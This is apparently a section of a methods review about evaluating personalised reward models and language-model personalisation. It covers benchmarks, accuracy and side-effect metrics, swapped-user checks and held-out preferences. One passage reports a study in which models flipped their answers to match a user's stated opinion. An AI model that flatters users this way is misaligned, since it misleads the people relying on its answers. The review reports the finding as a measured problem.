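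The breakdown by user also shows a problem with VPL. Its accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, as it would if VPL had collapsed in the way Kim and Kim describe.

**New users.** Dong and colleagues also tested the methods with 30, 100 or 300 pairs from new PersonalLLM users. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, the same as individual models trained on the full dataset. The pooled model scored 74%. Training it further on the new user's pairs reduced this to 71–73%, and using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%.

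GPO's result is encouraging, but it comes from users who never contradict themselves, so thirty choices from a real person would contain less information. GPO also scored only 51% on P-SOUPS, so its success on PersonalLLM did not extend to users with more sharply opposed preferences.

### Loss of general ability

Fitting a reward model to particular users may make it worse at judging answers in general. To test for this, Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that performed well on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model picks the better of two answers. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench again.

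| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Pooled, after P-SOUPS | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| Individual, after P-SOUPS | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Pooled, after PersonalLLM | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Individual, after PersonalLLM | 88 | 83 | 94 |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and report a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. In their detailed results, however, the 20-point drop for individual models was in chat. Training on P-SOUPS lowered these models' safety scores by 10 points and their reasoning scores by 7, while training on TL;DR lowered neither.

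The pooled models, which contain no personalisation, lost more points than the individual models in every row of the table. After training on P-SOUPS, the pooled model's safety score fell by 22 points and its reasoning score by 26. The damage seems to come more from training on these data, and perhaps from their contradictory labels, than from fitting individuals. An evaluator who compared the personalised model only with the original would blame personalisation for the loss, even though pooled training causes a larger one. These scores measure a reward model's judgement of other models' answers, not how safely a language model would behave after training on that reward.

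### Getting answers that differ in the right way

A pair of answers can reveal a preference only if the answers differ on the relevant dimension, and answers sampled from the same language model often don't. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers written to reflect different values, and found wide variation within each country. They then had 21 language models answer the same 60 everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one that reflected traditional values.

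Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, their choice cannot show this. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, but standard training methods still could not learn these differences in values from them.

Asking one model for four answers at once, and telling it that they should represent diverse values, worked better. The share of sets that included traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on the resulting choices learned people's values better than models trained on answers from 21 separate systems. To test depth, an evaluator could similarly ask for one explanation of a heat pump at each level, keeping the facts the same and the length similar.

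### Matching answers for quality

The answers should also be equally good, or a model can pick the right one without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues tried to achieve this in *Personalized RewardBench*, their benchmark of 2,830 pairs, each for a different user. The questions come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a collection of StackExchange questions whose askers also explained in detail what they needed. LaMP-QA turns the key points of each explanation into a *rubric*, a list of aspects that a good answer for that person should cover (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, 2026).

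Ma and colleagues built each pair as follows:

1. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the question and ten relevant earlier posts by the same person.
2. It wrote the "chosen" answer, in at most 100 words, with instructions to cover the rubric.
3. It wrote the "rejected" answer from the same material and under the same word limit, but with instructions to avoid everything in the rubric.
4. Five annotators divided up the pairs and scored every answer for accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and fit to the rubric. Answers with problems went back for rewriting, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

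Using the same writer, question, background and word limit removes many unwanted differences between the two answers. But telling the model to avoid what the asker needs can make the answer worse for anyone. In Ma and colleagues' example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor, and the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and suggests what to propose. The rejected answer advises refocusing the thesis on newer interests but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. Even a reader who knows nothing about the student can see that the chosen answer deals with the question and the rejected one doesn't.

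The human scores show the same problem across the benchmark. Rejected answers scored lower on relevance as well as helpfulness. Their relevance scores averaged between 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in each subject area, compared with almost 5 for the chosen answers.

### What the benchmark measures

The top score, 75.94%, came from Gemini 3 Flash without the user's history. Ma and colleagues think it was helped by preferences that most users share, such as clear structure and practical advice. When they gave the same model the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They attribute the gap of more than 20 points to preferences particular to each user.

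The near-perfect score shows that the pairs follow their rubrics, but not that anyone could work out a rubric from ten old posts. The highest accuracy possible for a model that sees only the user's history may therefore be much lower. Adding those posts directly to a reward model's input made it less accurate. Ma and colleagues had more success when a separate model first predicted the rubric from the posts. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without any history.

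They also trained five methods with and without a summary of the user, and tested them in three subject areas. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the summary improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to 7.4 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it helped in only 5 of the 15. These differences are the benchmark's evidence about personalisation, and they are much less consistent than a reader would expect from the headline accuracy.

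Because each user has only one question, the benchmark also cannot separate a lasting preference from a need that arose once. Asha wants terse, technical answers on many subjects, whereas the PhD student wanted advice about a single conversation with a supervisor. *Personalized RewardBench* mainly tests whether an answer covers what the asker needed on that occasion, which is useful but different from testing a stable preference for length, depth or warmth.

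**Checks for shortcuts.** To test whether superficial style was enough to identify the chosen answers, Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on either the frequency of 150 common function words or features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style is not a reliable cue, but guessing would score 50%, and some of the reward models they tested scored below 65%.

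In a second, more reassuring check, another language model paraphrased every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. Each of six reward models changed in average accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so exact wording probably matters little. But paraphrasing doesn't fix an answer that misses the question, so this check cannot rule out differences in quality.

A different design would deal with both problems. An evaluator could write one answer for Asha and another for Ben, and include the pair twice, once with each of them as the user. Each answer is then right for one user and wrong for the other, so a model that has no information about the user picks the same answer both times and scores exactly 50%, even if one answer is better written. The evaluator should still check the labels against real choices, because Asha may prefer Ben's answer if it is clearly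 better. Keeping only the pairs on which users disagree is reasonable for this purpose, provided the evaluator reports how many pairs were removed.

### Does the score predict later performance?

A benchmark for reward models is most useful if the models that do well on it also lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then scored the answers against the users' rubrics. The table ranks the reward models by average score across the three subject areas.

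| Reward model | Benchmark | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark identified the best reward model, but the one it ranked last came second in both practical tests. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement as

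ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 26 for best-of-16 and 22 for reinforcement learning, so the correlations are 0.26 and 0.37. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are statistically robust because each accuracy figure rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area, giving a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The number of pairs determines how precise each model's score is, but the precision of a correlation across models also depends on the number of models. The ranks are also less certain than this argument suggests, since the third and fourth models on the benchmark differ by only about 0.1 points on average.

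Two rival benchmarks, built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, had lower correlations, ranging from 0.03 to 0.14. But the comparison favoured *Personalized RewardBench*, because the practical tests used its own questions and rubrics. Ma and colleagues also report a score of about 0.92 out of 1 on NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to ordering the top models correctly. With six models, about two thirds of the maximum score comes from putting the best one first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The results are consistent with the benchmark being useful, but testing that would require many more reward models.

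### A checklist for collecting the data

- Collect each user's preferences on several dimensions, including choices in which those preferences conflict. With four dimensions, eight pairs for each dimension and two for each of the six possible conflicts come to 44 choices per user.
- Repeat some pairs after a few days, with the answers in the opposite positions. Otherwise, someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent. Eight repeats from each of 40 users would give the agreement rate to within roughly 5 points.
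- Counterbalance the pairs, so that each answer is the preferred one for as many users as reject it and appears first half the time. Check that the two answers are equally accurate and relevant, and that each one deals with the question.
- Include a baseline that never sees the user but has the same training data and test items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the answer that used their personal information in 38.7% of comparisons under ordinary instructions, and the answer written without it in 41.9%. A comparison between two personalised systems would have missed that.

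## Scoring dimensions, users and side effects

Once an evaluator has collected users' choices, the first thing to calculate is a model's accuracy for each user u on each dimension d:

A(u, d) = correct predictions / test pairs for user u on dimension d

The table gives invented results for the three heat-pump users, as percentages, with the pooled model's accuracy in brackets.

| User | Length | Depth | Warmth | Average |
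|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90 (40) | 85 (75) | 65 (65) | 80 (60) |
| Ben | 50 (65) | 80 (40) | 80 (75) | 70 (60) |
| Chloe | 95 (75) | 90 (75) | 85 (75) | 90 (75) |
| Average | 78 (60) | 85 (63) | 77 (72) | 80 (65) |

The personalisation gain is the difference between the two figures in each cell. It averages 15 points, and all three users gain overall. However, Ben loses 15 points on length, which could happen if the model cannot represent a preference for a middle level. Readers would miss this loss if they looked only at Ben's average or the average for length.

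Testing both models on the same pairs gives a more precise estimate of the gain. If, out of 1,000 pairs, the personalised model alone is right on 120 and the pooled model alone is right on 80, the gain is 4 points. Its uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs on which just one model is right, and the standard error is about √200 / 1,000, or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 7 points. It should be wider if a few users supplied most of the pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble one another.

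### The worst-served users

A personalised model can be worse than the pooled model for the people who need personalisation most. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) split PersonalLLM's artificial users into a majority with common preferences and a minority with rare ones. The table shows the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | All users | Minority | Majority |
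|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 83.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
| VPL | 81.3 | 50.3 | 86.7 |
| Learned user embeddings | 86.5 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

GPO, which adapted well to new users in Dong and colleagues' comparison, scored nearly 23 points lower than the pooled model on the minority group. Its overall average was less than 3 points lower, because the minority counts for only 15% of that average. PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' method, trains specialised reward models, one for each group, and then a single model to reproduce their scores. It improved on the pooled model for both groups. On another dataset, DSP, it raised minority accuracy from 31% to 74% and left majority accuracy at 79%.

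*P-GenRM* (2026), which introduces another personalised reward model, reports a *macro* average. It calculates accuracy within each group of similar users and then averages the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. On PRISM, the macro average was 65.2% and the ordinary average was 65.3%. Small groups therefore did about as well as large ones overall, but one small group could still have done badly if another did well, so the evaluator also needs to report the lowest group score.

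The lowest score among users can be misleading when each user supplies few pairs. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 20 users, and each user has 20 test pairs, the lowest observed score will average about 62% by chance alone. To avoid this bias, an evaluator can use half of each user's pairs to identify the worst-served users and report those users' accuracy on the other half.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show that testing each user on only a few items can make personalisation seem to benefit only a few people. They tested a model on about five items for each of 323 users, and measured how much its accuracy changed when they replaced the user's history with someone else's. A tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total change. The changes were almost as unequal when the researchers reshuffled the results among users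 so that no real differences between people remained.

### The swapped-user check

Replacing one user's profile with another's is a direct way to test whether a model uses the profile at all. The measure is

drop = accuracy with the user's own profile − accuracy with another user's profile.

Both accuracies measure how often the model correctly predicts the original user's choices. Suppose a model predicts 90% of Asha's choices on length. If the evaluator gives it Chloe's profile instead, its accuracy should fall sharply, because Chloe wants long answers. If it stays at 90%, the model is not using the profile's information about length.

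Accuracy on technical depth should stay the same, since Asha and Chloe both want high depth. The evaluator should therefore calculate the drop for each dimension separately, using only swaps between users who want different levels of that dimension.

A large drop is harder to interpret than no drop. Romanova and colleagues studied a system that assigns news articles to 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. They compared the user's own history with several replacements.

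| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| None at test time | 74.5% |
| None in training or at test time | 77.1% |

The personalised model was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without any history. The random swap exaggerates this gain. It lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from the harm done by the wrong history, which pushed accuracy 7.9 points below that of the model trained without one. Removing the history only at test time also overstates the gain, at 4.8 points, because the model has learned to rely on the missing information.

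Much of the harm came from a change of topic. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, a random swap still lowered performance by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original drop. If someone's history is full of political articles, that helps the model classify the next one without revealing anything else about the person.

The result also depended on whether the users had appeared in training. In a separate experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new users (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). This may be because the model had partly learned to recognise its training users.

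A history can help even when it belongs to someone else. In a small test on tagging films, the model scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. An evaluator who compared only the user's own history with no history would have attributed a gain of about 5 points to personalisation, although a random user's history gave nearly as large a gain. *Less Is Personal* (2026) also considers whether a profile merely provides useful examples of the task, and checks this by replacing records in the profile with similar ones from other people.

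For a test of preferences, the best replacement for Asha's history would come from someone who asks about the same topics but likes long answers. If the profile is a written description, the evaluator can change only "terse" to "verbose". *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar change to users' opinions, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides when the stated preference was reversed. The profile clearly affected the answers, but the effect was sycophancy, which developers of personalised models don't want. A drop in score after a swap therefore shows that a model uses the profile, but not whether using it helps. The evaluator can measure that by the model's gain over a pooled model.

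### Pairs, best of four and rephrased requests

In use, a reward model often has to pick from more than two answers, and people word the same request in different ways. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark for both. It has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, which they constructed as follows:

1. They took a prompt from an existing benchmark and had language models write four answers in different styles. Each style specifies one of five levels for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence.
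2. A language model compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each one, designed to make that answer the only suitable choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.
3. Language models paraphrased each new prompt twice, so every instance has four answers and 12 prompts.

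Any two of the four styles differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on each of four dimensions.

Suppose a reward model scores the right answer 2.1 and the other three answers 2.4, 1.5 and 0.3. *Pairwise accuracy* compares the right answer with each of the others, so the model scores two out of three. *Best-of-four accuracy* counts only whether the right answer comes first, so the model scores zero. *Ranking consistency* is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a request give the same ranking of all four answers. If a paraphrase moved the right answer into first place, the case would count as inconsistent, even though the new ranking is better.

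Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of open-weight models. Some are trained reward models, and others are general language models instructed to rate or rank the answers. For reference, the table includes a random ranking and a model that ranks the four answers in the same order for every prompt.

| Method | Pairwise | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
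| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Same order for every prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Different models had the highest pairwise and best-of-four scores, and the two differed greatly in consistency. With Qwen3-235B, rewording a request usually changed the ranking.

Consistency means little without accuracy, as the last row shows. Two models trained by direct preference optimisation had consistency scores of 56% and 59%, about the same as Skywork's, but their pairwise accuracy was only 54% to 55%. Each answer in RMGAP is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so judging general quality does not improve accuracy.

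A best-of-four choice is correct only if the right answer outscores all three others. If errors in those three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would imply a best-of-four accuracy of 0.70³, or 34%. The actual figure is 49%, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer, which tends to lose several of them at once when its score is too low. It loses an average of 0.9 comparisons per prompt. Those losses fall on about 51% of prompts, averaging nearly 1.8 each, whereas independent errors would spread them over 66% of prompts, averaging about 1.4 each.

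The 15 points above the independent prediction are not evidence of skill, because a random ranking also beats its independent prediction, with 25% instead of 0.50³, or 12.5%. A model with 70% pairwise accuracy still picked the wrong answer out of four about half the time, which is what matters to a developer. In principle, the same pairwise score is compatible with a best-of-four accuracy anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how the errors cluster, so the evaluator has to measure best-of-four accuracy directly.

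Ties can distort these scores too. When Qwen2.5-7B rated each answer separately, its pairwise accuracy was 43.8%, below chance. This is probably because the model often gave both answers the same rating, which Zhou and Li's formula counts as incorrect. Counting a tie as half correct would distinguish a model that rates both answers equally from one that rates the wrong answer higher.

RMGAP's prompts state or strongly imply the preference, so it tests whether a reward model can read a preference, not whether it can infer one from a user's past choices. Its scores are therefore not comparable with LoRe's scores on new PRISM users. Any system that puts a written profile in the prompt still needs to be able to read preferences.

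RMGAP also cannot show which preferences a model recognises well. The four styles usually differ on several dimensions at once, so a model could often find the right answer from its length alone. The styles are also so far apart that the test doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish answers that differ by a single level of formality. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the ranking of reward models might change with human-written text, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

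### Attributes that matter only sometimes

RMGAP treats every dimension of an answer's style as part of the preference. In *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), only some attributes count for a given user and question. Li and colleagues imagine someone who wants technical terms when studying medicine for an exam, but plain language during their own medical emergency.

PrefDisco combines problems from ten existing benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, with 100 simulated users. For each of 10,000 combinations, a language model decides which attributes matter, what the user wants on each one and how much weight it has. Another language model then grades the answer on each relevant attribute, with a top grade of 5. The overall fit is

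fit = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where gⱼ is the grade on attribute j, wⱼ is its weight and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the person in the emergency gives plain language a weight of 0.7 and reassurance a weight of 0.3. An answer graded 5 for plain language and 2 for reassurance scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, while an answer graded 3 and 5 scores 3.6. The first answer scores higher despite offering little reassurance, which the evaluator can show by reporting the grades alongside the total. If the person were studying for an exam, reassurance might have no weight, and plain language might count against the answer.

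To measure how well a model finds out what users want, Li and colleagues compare three conditions. The model answers without knowing anything about the user, after asking up to five questions, or with the full profile. The normalised score is

100 × (fit after questions − fit without information) / (fit with full profile − fit without information).

If the three fits are 3.0, 3.3 and 4.0, in the order of the conditions, the score is 30, so the questions achieved 30% of the possible improvement. A negative score means the generic answer suited the user better than the one given after the questions.

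The 21 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest were from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, 61 (29.0%) had negative scores, and the highest score was 40.3. The models could ask five questions but asked fewer than 1.5 on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. The drop with the full profile suggests that following preferences itself lowers accuracy, separately from the effect of a longer conversation. Most of the loss came from mathematics and logic, while accuracy on everyday reasoning improved. A wrong answer in the right style would score well on fit alone, so Li and colleagues count an answer as successful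 only if it is also correct.

The normalised score is unstable when the full profile barely improves the fit. If the fit grade is 3.0 without information and 3.1 with the full profile, a drop of only 0.1, to 2.9, after questions gives a score of −100. The size of a negative score is therefore less informative than its sign, and even the sign can be due to chance when the score is close to zero.

The choice of relevant attributes is a more serious concern because the rest of the score depends on it. Li and colleagues had three people check that choice in 20 scenarios, each with ten attributes that the language model had labelled relevant and ten that it had not. The model's labels matched the majority of the annotators 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. PrefDisco is a good design for testing context-dependent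 preferences, but its labels may often miss what a real person would care about in a given context.

### Side effects

If Asha asks for a more technical answer, she probably doesn't want it to be colder too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measure such side effects when language models rewrite texts (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, 2025). They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas such as a word count. Each text is then a point in four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it specifies a move to another point.

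Consider only reading difficulty and formality. A text starts at (0.5, 0.5), and the user wants it to be harder to read but equally formal, so the goal is (0.9, 0.5). The model's version is at (0.8, 0.7). It falls 0.1 short on difficulty and has a side effect of 0.2 on formality. Chang and colleagues calculate three measures from these points:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | Distance from the output to the goal | √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 |
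| Miscalibration | Error along the requested direction, divided by the requested movement | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Orthogonality | Movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement | 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.55 |

The developer could not work out what to fix with the steering error alone. An output at (0.68, 0.5) has the same error of 0.22, but its only problem is that it doesn't go far enough, which a stronger request might fix. For the output at (0.8, 0.7), a stronger request might make the text even more formal.

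Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every goal required changes on three of the four dimensions, and the prompt described these changes in phrases such as "slightly more formal". Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random outputs. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718. At that level, a text moves about as far in unrequested directions as it does in the requested one.

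Models had particular trouble with requests that go against the usual correlations between features. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.404 when it had to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when the directions were opposite. A test that used only common requests, such as "longer and more formal", would miss much of this problem.

However, orthogonality reflects uneven fulfilment of requests as well as side effects. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.4 in both difficulty and formality, and the model increases difficulty by 0.4 but leaves formality alone. Orthogonality is 0.71 because the text moved at 45 degrees to the request, even though nothing changed that the user wanted to keep. Each goal requests three changes, so the median of 0.718 combines unwanted changes with uneven fulfilment. To measure side effects, evaluators should also report the average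 change on the dimensions that the user did not mention.

**Attempts to reduce side effects.** Changing the prompt had little effect on orthogonality. Best-of-N sampling, with steering error as the score, worked better, but doubling N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Chang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to change either difficulty or formality without affecting the other. The table shows the mean results for three rewards.

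| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on orthogonality alone nearly eliminated sideways movement but left the texts further from their goals than before. The untrained model's low orthogonality is partly due to its returning the original text unchanged for 13.2% of the prompts, which produces no side effects.

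Training on the full steering error stopped the copying and greatly reduced the error. Chang and colleagues also report that it almost closed the gap in orthogonality between requests to change both features in the same direction and requests to change them in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because orthogonality got worse for the easier same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For the opposite-direction requests it barely improved, falling from 0.330 to 0.317.

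**Styles that need a judge.** A human or model has to judge styles such as warmth, because no formula can measure them the way a word count measures length. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adopt each of 13 styles, such as friendly, expert or polite. A model judge compared each answer with a neutral one of similar length and picked the one that showed more of a given style. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made answers less professional in six of the eight models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's friendly answers won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism.

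Across all pairs of a requested style and a different judged style, the win rate differed from 50% by 16.6 points on average. Many of these shifts are harmless or even welcome, as when an expert answer is also more informative. Win rates also measure how often a change occurs rather than how large it is, so a tiny loss of professionalism in every answer would give a win rate of 0%. Training and prompting often restored the weakened style, but usually weakened the requested one. Cho and colleagues suggest that the same words can create both impressions, in which case no method could separate the two completely.

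**Effects on ability and safety.** Personalisation can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with style, like the loss of general ability that Dong and colleagues found in reward models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope to measure this for language models. They were mainly interested in activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. SteerScope has 15 metrics, including how clearly the answer expresses the requested concept, how fluent it is, performance on tests of knowledge and mathematics, resistance to harmful requests, and how well the effect carries over to other languages. For each ability k and steering strength α, the side effect is

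Δₖ(α) = score without steering − score with steering at strength α.

A positive value means that steering did harm. A weak intervention can look safe only because it does very little, so Yang and colleagues measure side effects at several strengths, plot the average side effect against steering success, and compare methods along the whole curve.

The evaluation covered 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Every activation-steering method that expressed the requested concepts more clearly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average. On the smaller model, prompting raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered the score for relevance to the user's instruction by 0.11. A method called A-PSR raised expression by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. An evaluator who measured only expression would therefore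 choose A-PSR and miss the larger loss of relevance. The models are small and most of the concepts are not user preferences, so the results do not establish which method is best for personalisation.

The average side effect can also hide damage. It gives equal weight to 11 metrics, so a loss of 0.55 on resistance to harmful requests, with no change elsewhere, would produce an average loss of only 0.05. An improvement on one metric can cancel out harm on another. Developers should set a maximum acceptable loss for each important ability before they look at the average.

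### Good scores from useless models

Before relying on any of these measures, an evaluator can check whether a model that is useless for personalisation could score well on it. Each example below scores well on one measure, and the last column gives a second measure that reveals the failure.

| Measure | Model that scores well | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | A pooled model, where 90% of users agree, scores 90% | Its personalisation gain is 0 |
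| Equal accuracy across users | A model that guesses is equally bad for everyone | Its average accuracy is 50% |
| Drop when users are swapped | A model that the wrong history misleads but the right history doesn't help | Its gain over a model trained without histories is 0 |
| Ranking consistency | A model that ignores the prompt scores 100% | Its pairwise accuracy on RMGAP is 50% |
| Fit to preferences | A model that gives wrong answers in the right style | Its accuracy on the problems is 0% |
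| Absence of side effects | A model that returns the text unchanged | Its miscalibration is 1 |
| Miscalibration | A model that makes exactly the requested change but alters everything else | Its steering error is high |

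## Testing on preferences left out of training

If preferences about warmth are left out of training, an evaluator should test separately how well a model infers Chloe's taste in warmth from her other preferences and how well it adapts after seeing some of her choices about warmth. There is a limit to how accurately any model can infer one preference from others.

### How much a model can guess

Suppose half of all users want warm answers, half want long ones, and the two preferences have a correlation of 0.2. Out of 100 people, the numbers would be:

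| | Want long answers | Want short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Want a warm tone | 30 | 20 |
| Want a neutral tone | 20 | 30 |

Suppose 30 in 50 users who want long answers also want warm ones. If the only information about a user is that they want long answers, the best prediction is that they want warm ones too. This will be right 60% of the time, and no model could do better with the same information. For any two evenly split yes-or-no preferences with correlation ρ, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one from the other is (1 + |ρ|)/2.

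Knowing more about the user slowly raises the maximum accuracy in predicting a left-out preference. If three known preferences each have a correlation of 0.2 with warmth and are otherwise unrelated to one another, predicting warmth from the majority of the three is right 65% of the time. With nine such preferences, it is right 73% of the time.

An uneven split can eliminate the gain from personalisation. If 80% of people want warmth, a pooled model that always predicts "warm" is right 80% of the time. With the same correlation of 0.2, 88% of people who like long answers want warmth, as do 72% of those who like short ones. "Warm" is still the best prediction for both groups, so the gain is zero.

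A model stereotypes users when it treats a weak link between preferences as a strong one, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal this. Suppose 60% of users who like long answers also want warm ones. A model that assigns a 95% probability to each of these users wanting warm answers is right 60% of the time, and so is a model that assigns 60%. The penalty −ln(probability given to the actual choice) distinguishes them, averaging 1.23 for the overconfident model and 0.67 for the other. The overconfident model does even worse than one that always assigns 50%, which averages 0.69.

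If a model scores well above the ceiling, an evaluator should suspect that it was given some evidence about warmth or that the test users are more predictable than real people.

Simulated users' answers often depend more on their recorded attributes than real people's answers do. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated survey respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real person in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. In the simulated answers, the attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human total with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

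The extra predictability did not make the simulations more accurate. An estimate of what people with given attributes typically answer had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, while the simulated answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26. Simulated answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated with one another, varying in about five independent ways across the 15 questions, compared with nearly ten for people's answers.

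*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that simulated philosophers' views on different questions correlate too strongly. It also cites evidence that language models predict fairly well how attitudes are related on average, so they may have more trouble simulating individuals than predicting patterns across a population.

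These studies concern social attitudes, not preferences about answers, but the risk is similar. If an evaluator tells a language model to play someone who likes long, technical answers, the model has to fill in how warm that person likes answers to be, and may do so from a stereotype. It is safer to measure how often these preferences occur together in real people and assign the simulated users' preferences for warmth in the same proportions.

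### What a few examples add

Direct evidence about a preference is usually much more useful than a guess from another preference. Suppose users follow their preferences in 80% of choices, so a model can predict at most 80% of them correctly. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, a model that knows for certain that someone likes long answers can predict 56% of their choices about warmth. If it instead knows one earlier choice about warmth, it can predict 68%, and with three it can predict 74%.

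An evaluator can measure both abilities by giving the model zero, one, two, four and eight examples on the held-out dimension. The score with no examples, compared with the pooled model's score, measures inference, and the improvement as examples are added measures adaptation. Written statements such as "I like an encouraging tone" should be tested separately, because following an instruction is easier than working out a preference from choices.

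*P-GenRM* reports how accuracy changes with the number of examples per user, but for choices in general, not for a held-out dimension. Its reward model writes out a user's likely criteria before it scores the answers. On personalised data from Chatbot Arena, it predicted 59.8% of choices with one example per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A pooled reward model, which ignores differences between users, predicted 67.2%, so personalising from only one or two examples was less accurate than not personalising.

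The same study found that inferred preferences from similar users helped when added to a user's own, but were a poor replacement for them. The model's accuracy was 66.9% when it scored answers using only the inferred preferences of eight similar users, and 73.6% when it used eight inferences about the user's own preferences. Adding four similar users to those eight inferences raised accuracy to 74.3%.

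Some methods cannot adapt to certain new preferences, however many examples they get. For example, if none of the base rewards in PReF or LoRe responds to warmth, the developer has to train a new base reward.

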